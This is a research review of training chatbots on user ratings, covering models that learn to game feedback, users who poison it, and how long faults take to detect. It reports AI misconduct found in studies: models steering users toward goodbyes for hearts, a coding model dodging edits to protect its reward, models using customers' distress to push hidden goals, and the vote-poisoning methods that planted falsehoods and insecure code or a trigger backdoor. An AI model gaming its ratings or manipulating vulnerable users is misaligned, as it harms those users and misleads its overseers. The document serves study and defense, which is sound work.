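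### Real users and newer models

Both experiments used models that are now old and small. Han and colleagues found a much milder effect in the only study here that trained a chatbot on real users' reactions and measured the results in a live test. They trained three versions of a larger Llama model for Meta AI, giving the reward model for heart reactions a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared the versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts each.

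| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, and the trained models moved conversations towards a goodbye. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and in one case answered a greeting with a farewell. This is a clear case of a model shaping the ratings it gets from real people, but the tactic was easy to see. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a subtler tactic would do more harm. Han and colleagues checked replies by hand and with a classifier for positive tone, and say these methods can miss subtler changes in behaviour.

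Cursor's Composer learned something similar from programmers. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made to their code, so it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues found that it had begun to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the team hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

They argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real, because people who need working code complain, and each attempt becomes "a bug report". This is a good argument about programming, but it is much weaker when a user is grateful for false reassurance.

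A model may also affect which requests it gets. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can raise its score in an A/B test without answering any request better, if it leads users to send more of the requests it already handles well. A chatbot that responded coldly to difficult questions might score better once people stopped asking them.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models were told to stay truthful. These are relative increases, so the 188.6% rise may have started from a small base.

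Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether 15 models, some of them released in 2026, would exploit a weakness a customer mentioned. In one case, a customer short of money asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

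Of the 15 models, 12 used customers' distress or money trouble in this way. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol was an exception, pushing the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies. The models were instructed to pursue the goal, so the study doesn't show that training on ratings would produce such behaviour. But it found that many current models can adapt their persuasion to a single sentence about a person's circumstances, so a company can't assume that a model will struggle to recognise vulnerable users.

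Customers may not notice either. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds that people chose the worse option five- to eightfold. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

However, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of open models and found that most of it was present before preference training began. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average in those four, so it can't be the main source of ordinary flattery in these models. But the models were trained on fixed datasets, not on repeated rounds of reactions from their own users, and general tests like these can miss behaviour aimed at a few people. If models already flatter users before receiving any ratings,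 training on approval also has more flattering replies to reinforce.

### How much the simulated users matter

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made their simulated users reward harm, so their results show what happens when a model is trained on such ratings, but not how often real people give them. They argue that a small minority of such users is enough for a model to learn harmful behaviour. Evidence from Claude supports them, since conversations that seemed to confirm users' false beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

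The simulation also made every user's satisfaction available for training, whereas real users rate few of their conversations. If 2% of a million conversations involve vulnerable users and they rate 0.5% of them, the company gets only 100 ratings from this group. A service with 100 million conversations would get 10,000. Nobody has shown how many such ratings a model needs before it starts to treat these users differently. Companies also usually combine approval with other reward signals, which may limit the behaviour, as they partly did at Meta.

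Williams and colleagues relied partly on the human study by Wen and colleagues to show that the effect extends to real people. A critique co-written by Carroll, who co-led the simulated study, has since weakened that support. Williams and colleagues also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is suggestive, but there are only a few such cases, and companion apps may attract more vulnerable people in the first place.

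A direct test would mean repeatedly releasing a model that might manipulate vulnerable people and training it on their reactions. Williams and colleagues say they didn't try this because of the cost and the ethics. Companies that train on their users' ratings already do much the same thing, though usually with more safeguards. They could find out whether their models learn to shape those ratings by comparing how each new version treats people who seem vulnerable with how it treats everyone else.

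## Can a few users corrupt the feedback on purpose?

Users can deliberately distort feedback in two ways. Some exaggerate a preference they hold, so that a model shared by everyone moves closer to their taste. Others give false ratings to plant a behaviour, such as a lie that the model will repeat to other users, which is an attack known as feedback poisoning. Developers need a fairer way of combining people's ratings to deal with exaggeration, and they have to detect or outweigh poisoned feedback.

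### How exaggeration pays

Suppose three users say how blunt a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the company uses the mean of their answers. Ana wants 4, Ben wants 5 and Carla wants 6. If all three are honest, the chatbot is set to 5. If Carla says 9 instead, it is set to 6, which is what she wanted. Ana can bring it back down only by exaggerating too.

The table shows what happens if the company uses the median, the middle one of the three answers, while Ana and Ben stay honest.

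| Carla's answer | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (honest) | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

Under the median, Carla gains nothing by overstating, because the middle answer is still Ben's. Understating can only move the result away from her. The same is true for Ana in the opposite direction, and Ben already has the result he wants. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting. The median has this property when each person has one favourite point on a line and likes the result less the further it is from that point.

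Carla can't turn a rating of 6 into a 9 with a thumbs-up button, but she can press it more often than other people do. She can also pretend to care about something she doesn't when she compares replies side by side. In a chatbot version of an example from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), one user cares only about brevity and another only about sources. Reply A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and reply B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on sources. Total satisfaction is 1 with A and 0.75 with B, so a company that wants to please both users trains towards A.

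Now the first user answers as if they disliked sources as much as they liked brevity. Their apparent satisfaction with A falls to 0, the total for A falls to 0.5, and so B wins. The first user's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other user's falls from 0.5 to 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. In this worst case, the rater overstates a preference about a feature nobody else cares about, so no other rating counteracts it. The effect is tiny on a popular question. If a million users gave their views on bluntness, Carla's exaggeration would move the mean by three millionths of a point. Exaggeration is a danger mainly where few people rate, or where a group exaggerates together.

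Evidence that people deliberately corrupt chatbot feedback is indirect. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, point to weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain influence, and to online workers who falsely claim experience to get better-paid tasks, but neither group was rating a chatbot. Still, there is an incentive to misreport preferences in ordinary training. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), pooling the comparisons of people with different wishes amounts to a Borda count, a voting method that gives an option points for each rival ranked below it. Voters can therefore hurt a close rival of their favourite by ranking it last, even if they don't think it is the worst option.

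### What it costs to remove the incentive

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof way of training on the feedback of k people can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total satisfaction, or a tenth with ten raters. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting, which implies that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can be terrible for nearly everyone.

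The median avoids this result only because bluntness varies along a single scale. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend it to many qualities by estimating how much each rater values each quality, taking the median for each quality separately, and training cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. A rater can still gain a little by lying, but the limit on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each rater has answered, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

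The method assumes that a developer can adjust each quality without affecting the others. This is doubtful for a chatbot, because shorter answers usually have fewer sources. The method also needs many varied comparisons from each person, but most chatbot users rate hardly any of their conversations. Only proofs support the method, so its performance on a real language model is unknown.

A simpler approach is to count only which answer each person prefers and ignore how strongly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that voting this way on each question is strategyproof if people's preferences are weighted sums of a fixed set of features. Nobody gains by exaggerating because the strength of a preference doesn't count. Picking one person at random and following their wishes is also strategyproof.

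But the strength of users' preferences often matters when an answer does harm. If 60 users slightly prefer a chatbot that cheers on their plans and it seriously harms another 40, the 60 win the vote. Wojtowicz and colleagues also derive rules that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. A company using them would have to know how strongly people feel, which again gives users a reason to exaggerate.

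Hao and Duan propose a way to resist manipulation when the truth eventually becomes known. Their example is a navigation service that asks drivers about traffic and later checks the answers against road sensors, of which California has nearly 40,000. All raters start with equal weight, and those who turn out to be right gain influence, which rewards honest reporting. They prove that the median does worse in this setting because it never gives full credit to the most accurate rater. A company could apply the method to answers it can check later, such as computer code. It could not do so for the man who stopped taking his blood pressure tablets, because it never sees his later readings.

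### Planting a falsehood with votes

The most direct evidence on poisoning by ordinary users comes from *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, July 2025), a study at MIT. The attacker, like any ordinary user, can choose what to ask and how to rate the reply but can't write the reply or directly change the training data. The attacker gets the model to state a chosen falsehood some of the time, rates those replies up and rates the truthful ones down. The researchers then trained the model on these ratings with KTO, a method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that Williams and colleagues also used with their simulated users.

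The attacks were meant to plant three things in the model: belief in an imaginary animal, false financial news, and a habit of writing code with a security check switched off. In each case, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. The table shows how often the model chose the attacker's option from two possible answers, and how often it produced the planted content when asked an open question.

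| What the attacker promoted | Two options, before | Two options, after | Open question, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An imaginary animal | 5% | 51–65% | no clear effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | no clear effect |
| Insecure code | – | 53% | 60% |

Scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the attack. The researchers also varied the amount of feedback in the news experiment. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They concluded that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, and suggested that ordinary feedback doesn't cancel them out because it is mostly about other things.

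The results for false facts are weaker than the two-option figures suggest. People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between a true statement and a false one, and when the researchers asked open questions, the model reverted to its earlier knowledge. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it produced false content only 16% of the time. The attack was also weaker with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. With DPO, the two-option figure was 11% and the open-question figure was 5%. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO result, which overstates the similarity.

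The code result is more worrying because it persisted on open questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it contradict what it knows. The model could already write both the safe and the unsafe version, so the votes only had to make it favour the unsafe one.

### How closely this resembles a commercial product

The set-up is partly realistic, since companies do train on their users' ratings and one determined person could submit 100 or 200 of them. When the researchers asked GPT-5, a much stronger model, to produce a chosen falsehood, it did so in about 43% of attempts. The attacker's first step can therefore work on a commercial model, but the researchers did not train such a model on the votes.

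The training was much simpler than a company's. The researchers used two open 7-billion-parameter models and a public dataset in place of real users' feedback. They trained on the ratings directly, whereas a company usually filters the data first and combines ratings with other reward signals. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test, and they contacted the main providers about the weakness. Their study shows that feedback can be used to corrupt a model in this simpler setup, but it doesn't show that somebody could change ChatGPT this way.

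Putting a reward model between the ratings and the chatbot may make poisoning harder. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model comply with harmful requests only when a message contained a certain signal, by reversing the preferred answer in some of the training comparisons. With DPO, which doesn't use a reward model, reversing 2% of the comparisons was enough, but with a reward model, reversing 5% had almost no effect.

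The protection failed when the researchers also tampered with the example answers used in an earlier stage of training, although neither kind of tampering had worked alone. A company that tested each stage separately would have underestimated the danger. Someone who only rates answers would find it hard to tamper with the earlier stage, so the combined attack is a greater risk from a dishonest data supplier.

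### Does an attacker need many votes or few?

Theoretical work seems to contradict the MIT result. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many invented comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset to make the trained model behave as they want. In its formulas, that number grows in proportion to the size of the honest dataset, which suggests that large companies are fairly safe.

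Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, considered an attacker who reverses existing comparisons rather than adding many new ones. In their simplified setting, each reversal pushes training by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, whatever state the model is in. An attacker can therefore look for a small set of reversals that add up to the push they want, though finding the best set is hard in general.

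These are the assumptions that separate the three pieces of work.

| | What the attacker can do | What the attacker knows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nika and colleagues | Add comparisons, with almost any content | The honest data and the training method | A number proportional to the honest data is enough |
| Yang, Xu and Lai | Reverse chosen comparisons in the existing data | The honest data and the training method | The minimum depends on how strongly the honest data oppose the target |
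| Hillel and colleagues | Rate the replies the model gives them | Nothing beyond what any user sees | 100 ratings had a clear effect on two-option questions |

Yang, Xu and Lai cite earlier theory by Nika and colleagues as showing that an attacker needs to add a large number of comparisons. Nika and colleagues proved only that such a number is sufficient. They also give a minimum for DPO, but the formula subtracts the size of the honest dataset, so the minimum becomes meaningless when that dataset is large.

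The minimum number of reversals is

reversals ≥ g / (2β)

where g is the strength with which the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's target, and β is a training setting that controls how much each comparison counts. Because g adds up the pull of every comparison, it normally grows with the amount of honest data on the matter. So reversal isn't a way for a handful of votes to defeat any number of honest ones. Yang, Xu and Lai also assume that a workable set of reversals exists, which isn't always true and is hard to check.

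Suppose 1,000 honest users have compared a true answer with a false one, and 900 preferred the true one. To make the false answer equally popular, an attacker must add 800 votes for it or reverse 400 existing votes. With only 100 honest votes, split the same way, the attacker must add 80 or reverse 40. If nobody has voted on the subject, a few added votes can decide which answer is preferred. A million votes on other subjects would make little difference to any of these figures.

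This would explain how 100 ratings could outweigh 10,000, since the ordinary feedback in the MIT experiment had little to do with the false headline. It also suggests that subjects with little feedback are the most vulnerable. If replies about an obscure medicine get only 100 ratings a month, one person could match that in an afternoon. Outsiders can add votes, but to reverse other people's they would need access to the stored data, which a staff member or data supplier might have.

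It isn't clear whether direct preference optimisation (DPO) or training with a reward model is harder to poison. Theoretical work by Nika and colleagues suggests that DPO is harder to poison when the attacker wants behaviour very unlike the model's own, but in experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, DPO was easier to poison.

### Dropping users who disagree too often

Meta tested a defence on real feedback from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to the American public in August 2022. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) had 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and knew that some users were trying to trick the system. About 30% of users sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the chatbot.

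User-based denoising trains a model on part of the feedback and uses it to predict the rest. If a user's ratings disagree with the predictions more often than a set limit, the company drops all of that user's ratings. Because the limit applies to a user's whole record, an honest user can make an occasional odd choice without being excluded.

Denoising raised the reward model's accuracy slightly, from 80.7% to 82.0%, measured on replies on which three paid annotators agreed. A model trained on 22,928 ratings from paid annotators did much better, reaching 88.8% with about a quarter as much data. Adding the denoised user feedback to those ratings raised accuracy only to 89.2%. The test included no planned attack, so it doesn't show whether denoising would have stopped the MIT attacker, who could probably have passed the filter by rating honestly on most subjects and lying about one.

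Hostile users were also fairly honest raters. In conversations with many toxic messages, annotators agreed with 81% of thumbs-up ratings, compared with 92% in ordinary conversations. A company that discarded ratings from everyone who was rude to its chatbot would lose a lot of genuine feedback.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a different test of reliability. The company shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who prefer the better model's answers. This avoids comparing users with the majority, but an attacker can still pass by choosing well on ordinary questions. The test also depends on the company being right about which answer is better. If the stronger model is also the more flattering one, a user who prefers the weaker model's frank answer loses influence.

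### Limiting each user's votes

A company can also cap the number of ratings it accepts from one person. With a cap of five per subject, an attacker who needs 100 ratings on one subject would need 20 accounts. Caps also limit exaggeration, because a user who can't show a stronger preference with one press of a button can still exaggerate by rating many times.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends something close to a cap. It advises developers to record how fast feedback arrives and who sends it, and to look for sudden changes such as a 400% rise in five-star ratings from one region. The advice is sensible, but the paper doesn't measure how many attacks such checks would catch or how many honest users they would flag. Someone who can open accounts cheaply in many places can get round both measures.

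Sudden changes in feedback also have innocent causes. A system that treated every burst of similar feedback as an attack might have discarded the first complaints about the OpenAI update that made its model flatter users.

### Training that tolerates reversed votes

In October 2026, the researchers behind the reversal attack published a defence that works without identifying false votes. The method in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) scores each comparison by how much damage it would do if somebody reversed it. The score depends only on how different the two answers are, so reversing a vote doesn't change its score. The developer assumes that an attacker has reversed at most K votes and deletes the K comparisons with the highest scores. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

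The test used 160,000 comparisons, with 48,000 (30%) reversed. The paper calls this a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. The table shows how much the trained model's choices differed from those of a model trained on clean data, where 0 means no difference.

| Attack | Comparison method | Deleting comparisons | Giving them less weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the most damaging comparisons | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
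| Aims at a chosen target | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

The first row uses ordinary DPO as the comparison method, while all three methods in the second row include an extra penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. The good result in the first row is expected because the attack reversed the same kind of comparison that the defence removes. Against an attacker with a target, deletion reduced the damage by only 9%.

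The defence loses data even when nobody attacks. Deleting 48,000 comparisons removes 30% of the data, and the researchers found that for smaller attacks the defence can do more harm than the attack. A developer also has to guess K. If the guess is too low, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defence discards honest data unnecessarily. The main experiments trained a simple model on fixed numerical descriptions of the answers, so they are limited evidence of how the method would work on a full chatbot. The method cannot identify which votes are false, so developers who want to remove poisoned records from stored data need an audit.

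Deleting comparisons between very different answers may also remove the ones that matter most for safety. Such pairs often consist of a warm reassurance and a firm warning, and a user's choice between those gives the company more information than a choice between two similar recipes.

### When the user who disagrees is right

Filters based on agreement assume that most raters are right, which fails when most people like a harmful answer. Suppose a chatbot tells people that they can stop their blood pressure tablets, and 95% of those who rate the reply approve. A model trained on this feedback predicts approval for such replies. A pharmacist has rated ten replies, giving a thumbs-down to six that were wrong about medicines and agreeing with the model's predictions on the other four. A filter that removes raters who disagree with the predictions more than 50% of the time discards all ten ratings.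 It keeps the ratings of patients who approved of the harmful advice, because they agree with the prediction.

BlenderBot users marked 2,272 replies as inappropriate, and paid annotators judged 46% of those to be good. Some of the users must have pressed the wrong button or been joking. Others may have noticed something that annotators, reading somebody else's conversation, did not. The figures don't distinguish these cases, and a filter that treated the annotators as correct would discard both kinds of report.

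More sophisticated methods can make the same mistake. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights their answers accordingly. It assumes that every comparison has one true preference, so it counts a departure from that preference as an annotator's error. The paper says this assumption isn't meant to impose a single correct answer, but the method still gives a lone dissenter's answers less weight. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for keeping records of disagreement, and notes that merging everyone's answers into one label rewards a model equally for being decisive whether or not people agree.

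There is still a good case for filtering, because a company that trains on everything lets anyone with a few hundred votes influence what its chatbot says about obscure subjects. But the company can keep suspicious ratings out of the training data and still have staff read a sample of them, sorted by subject. An attacker's false praise would then not affect the chatbot's training, and the pharmacist's six complaints about the same advice would reach someone who could check that advice.

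## How long does missing or distorted feedback delay detection?

Six complaints about the same bad advice are easy to act on once somebody reads them together, but they usually arrive scattered among thousands of others about slow answers and broken code. Staff who watch only the total number of complaints have to wait until the increase exceeds what chance would explain. That wait is part of the detection delay, the time between a harmful behaviour first reaching users and the developer recognising it.

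### A formula for the wait

Suppose a chatbot has N conversations a day, and users complain about a share b of them even when nothing is wrong. A new fault touches a share p of conversations and raises the complaint rate in those conversations by d. After t days, the fault has added

extra complaints = N p d t

Over the same period the company receives about N b t ordinary complaints. If complaints are rare and independent of each other, the standard deviation of that number, meaning the typical size of its chance variation, is about its square root:

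chance variation = √(N b t)

Suppose staff react when the extra complaints reach z standard deviations. Setting N p d t equal to z√(N b t) and solving for t gives

t = z² b / (N p² d²)

A hypothetical chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations a day and a usual complaint rate of 0.5%. A fault affects 0.8% of conversations and doubles their complaint rate to 1%. Staff use the common alarm threshold of three standard deviations above the usual number of complaints. They normally receive about 5,000 complaints a day, with a standard deviation of 71, so the 40 that the fault adds are too few to notice in one day's figures. After about 28 days, the fault has added 1,125 complaints, three times the standard deviation of 375 for that period, which just reaches the threshold. Chance could make the alarm come earlier or later, and the calculation assumes that the company knows its usual complaint rate exactly.

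Because p is squared, a fault half as common takes four times as long to find. It also does more damage in the meantime. The number of conversations affected before the alarm is

N p t = z² b / (p d²)

which comes to 225,000 in the example and would be 450,000 if the fault were half as common. N has dropped out of this formula. A company with ten times the traffic would notice the fault in about three days, but by then it would have affected just as many conversations.

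Better statistical methods can't remove the extra delay in detecting rare faults. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats monitoring as change-point detection. The developer keeps a running statistic and raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold, chosen to balance false alarms against delay. CUSUM, a standard method, accumulates evidence that the fault rate has changed. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review Xie co-wrote, gives its average delay as roughly h/D, where h is the threshold and D is the average evidence that each new observation adds.

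For a small rise in complaints, D is about N p² d² / (2b) per day, so the delay depends on the same quantities as in the simple formula. The average time between false alarms grows exponentially with h. In the example, where D is 0.16 a day, a company that wanted a tenth as many false alarms would take about 14 days longer to find the fault.

### When complaints are missing

The table changes one thing at a time in the example.

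| Change | Time until the alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 28 days |
| All users complain half as often | 56 days |
| Only the affected users' extra complaints halve | 112 days |
| The fault reaches 16% of conversations | Under two hours |
| Affected users complain no more than usual | Never |

Missing feedback delays detection most when it would have come from the people the fault has harmed. Halving all complaints delays detection less, because it also reduces the number of ordinary complaints that obscure the fault.

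If users like the fault, complaints fall and d is negative. Because the formula squares d, it still gives a time, but this is now the time until the company has strong evidence of an improvement. If the complaint rate in the affected conversations were 0.25 points lower than usual, the dashboard would show strong evidence of success after 112 days.

A model learned to target the 2% of simulated users who were vulnerable, and those users were pleased in the same way. If they had complained as in the example, staff would have had their signal in four or five days.

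Getting more people to report shortens the delay, but by less each time. If everyone complained twice as often, the delay would fall from 28 days to 14, and a second doubling would save only another seven. In *Modelling the Impact of Reporting Rates on Outbreak Detection*, Abell, Le and colleagues (2026) also found diminishing returns when they simulated foot-and-mouth disease on 40 Australian dairy farms, where an outbreak stays hidden until a farmer reports it. The reporting rate had its largest effect on the time to detection, and earlier detection led to smaller outbreaks. A software fault doesn't spread by itself as a disease does, but a later change elsewhere in the system can make it worse.

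### Looking inside smaller groups

Staff can shorten the wait by counting complaints separately for each topic, country or group of servers. Suppose all the affected conversations fall into one segment with a share g of the traffic. The segment has gN conversations a day, and the fault touches a share p/g of them. Putting these into the formula gives

t in the segment = z² b / (gN × (p/g)² × d²) = g × t

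If the fault affects only conversations about medicines, which make up 5% of traffic, checking those conversations separately cuts the delay from 28 days to 1.4. The fault still adds 40 complaints a day, but staff compare them with 250 ordinary complaints instead of 5,000.

Watching more segments produces more false alarms. Chance alone pushes a daily figure above a limit of three standard deviations about once in two years, so a company that watched 100 segments would get a false alarm about once a week. Raising the limit to 4.2 standard deviations would bring false alarms back to about one in two years. It would also roughly double the delay, to 2.8 days, which is still a tenth of the original wait.

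Splitting the figures is therefore worthwhile if one of the segments matches the fault. If the fault is spread evenly, each segment has fewer complaints but the same proportional increase, so detection in a 5% segment would take 20 times as long as in the total. For example, a bad server affects answers about recipes and medicines alike, so splitting complaints by topic would not expose it.

After OpenAI released a new model for its coding agent, Codex, on 15 September 2025, users complained for weeks that Codex had become worse. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's account of its investigation, neither staff's own use nor the main product figures gave any immediate sign of this. The team had to change the feedback command so that engineers could trace each report to the hardware that had produced the answer. It also encouraged users to send enough reports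 to expose a problem with any one configuration.

By 31 October the team had found several small causes and no large one. Tests on each type of hardware showed that older machines performed slightly worse, and figures on how many users came back gave this some support. A separate bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. With the example's other values, a company watching only its total complaints would need over nine months to notice a fault that rare.

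### Ordinary swings and rising standards

Real delays are longer than the formula suggests, because complaints also vary with weekends, outages, news stories and waves of new users. At 5,000 complaints a day, chance variation is only 1.4%, so ordinary swings look like faults. Quality engineers have the same problem with factory control charts. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* explains a correction that widens the control limits by a factor σ_z, estimated from how much the figure varies from one reading to the next.

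The delay then grows by the square of that factor:

t = σ_z² × z² b / (N p² d²)

If complaints typically vary by about 4% a day, three times as much as chance would produce, detection takes 253 days instead of 28. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that each day's variation is independent of the last. A wave of new users can affect complaints for months, and waiting longer doesn't average that out.

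There is good evidence that judgements of AI swing and drift in this way. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on the comparison site Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena. Visitors didn't know which models they were judging, and they could vote that both answers were bad. The researchers kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed. Allowing for events that affected all of a week's votes raised the uncertainty in their main estimate from 0.07 to 0.18 points. That increase corresponds to a detection delay more than six times as long.

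They also found that people became harsher. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024. Returning voters became harsher, and newcomers who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise, since it remained after the researchers adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. But their data had no prompt text, so they couldn't compare votes on identical questions.

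The monthly rise is a tenth of the average. If complaints in the example rose at that pace, the company would receive 500 more a day after a month, compared with the 40 added by the fault. Staff might mistake rising standards for a fault and search for a problem that doesn't exist. Or they might get used to the rise and dismiss complaints about a real fault as pickiness, which would be worse. Arena's voters enjoy comparing chatbots, so the pace may differ among ordinary users.

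The drift can be corrected because it affects all models at about the same time. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that change from the model's votes. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could do the same by keeping an old version in use for a small share of traffic and tracking the gap in feedback between it and the current version.

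### Comparing two versions at the same time

A control group also cancels out the effects of weekends and news stories, because these affect both groups. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix does this with canary tests, which are A/B tests on a small share of users. One test took 11 seconds to detect that a new version stopped some devices from playing films, and another took 65 seconds to detect that a version made films start slightly later. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

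The earlier method was slow because its statistical test was valid only if developers ran it once, at a set time. Developers ran it repeatedly to try to catch faults early, and each extra run raised the chance of a false alarm. The newer tests stay valid however often developers run them. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives a version for counts of events, such as errors, that allows the overall event rate to change during the test.

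Netflix's speed doesn't transfer to chatbot complaints, because its software logs every successful start automatically and nobody has to report anything. Rare faults are also much harder to see in a canary test. If a share s of users gets the new version and everyone else is the control group, the formula becomes

t = z² b / (N p² d² × s(1 − s))

With 10% of users on the new version, a fault that affected all of their conversations would show up in about half an hour, while one that affected 0.8% of them would take about 312 days. Small trial releases therefore protect well against broad faults but hardly at all against rare ones, unless staff use a more sensitive measure than complaints.

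### Two postmortems from Anthropic

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two periods in which Claude's answers got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and September 2025, and a later update on Claude Code covers March and April 2026.

| Fault | Began | Share affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% at the worst hour | From 4 September, complete on 18 September |
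| Stray foreign characters and obvious errors in code | 25 August 2025 | No figure | 2 September |
| Best next word sometimes dropped | 25 or 26 August 2025 | No figure | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | No figure | 7 April |
| Claude Code kept deleting its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | No figure | 10 April |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | No figure | 20 April |

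The routing fault of August 2025 is the closest real case to the worked example. Users began to complain in early August, but staff found it hard to tell these reports from normal variation. They opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the fault began, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. They deployed the first fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. This is close to the formula's 28 days only by coincidence, because only the 0.8% comes from Anthropic and the other inputs are invented.

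On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Two days later, the share of misrouted requests reached 16% for an hour. Complaints rose sharply on the 29th, which fits the formula, but staff didn't immediately connect them to a change that looked harmless. They had a strong signal that something was wrong but still had to find the cause, and Anthropic says it had no clear way to link complaints to its recent changes.

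The complaints were also contradictory. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to get the same server for follow-up messages, so some people had serious problems while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Counting complaints by server might have exposed the pattern much sooner.

The output fault, which put foreign characters in answers, got a faster response than the routing fault. Anybody who asks a question in English and gets Thai in the middle of the answer knows that something has broken, whereas a slightly worse answer could be bad luck. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a notice in which Anthropic admitted to 56.5 hours of worse answers from Claude Opus 4.1, ending on 28 August. Those dates match the output fault, although it lasted until 2 September in another model. By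 28 August, the routing fault had been running for more than three weeks.

Anthropic's tests before and after release missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules slowed the investigation because they restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't reported. An unreported failure added nothing to the count of complaints, and its cause was harder to find because engineers couldn't easily read the conversation. The restriction protects users, but it also makes each report more valuable.

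The delays in 2026 had other causes. Staff deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort after internal tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits. When users complained, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, and the company took 34 days to accept that it had made the wrong tradeoff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the company's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic denies that it lacked transparency.

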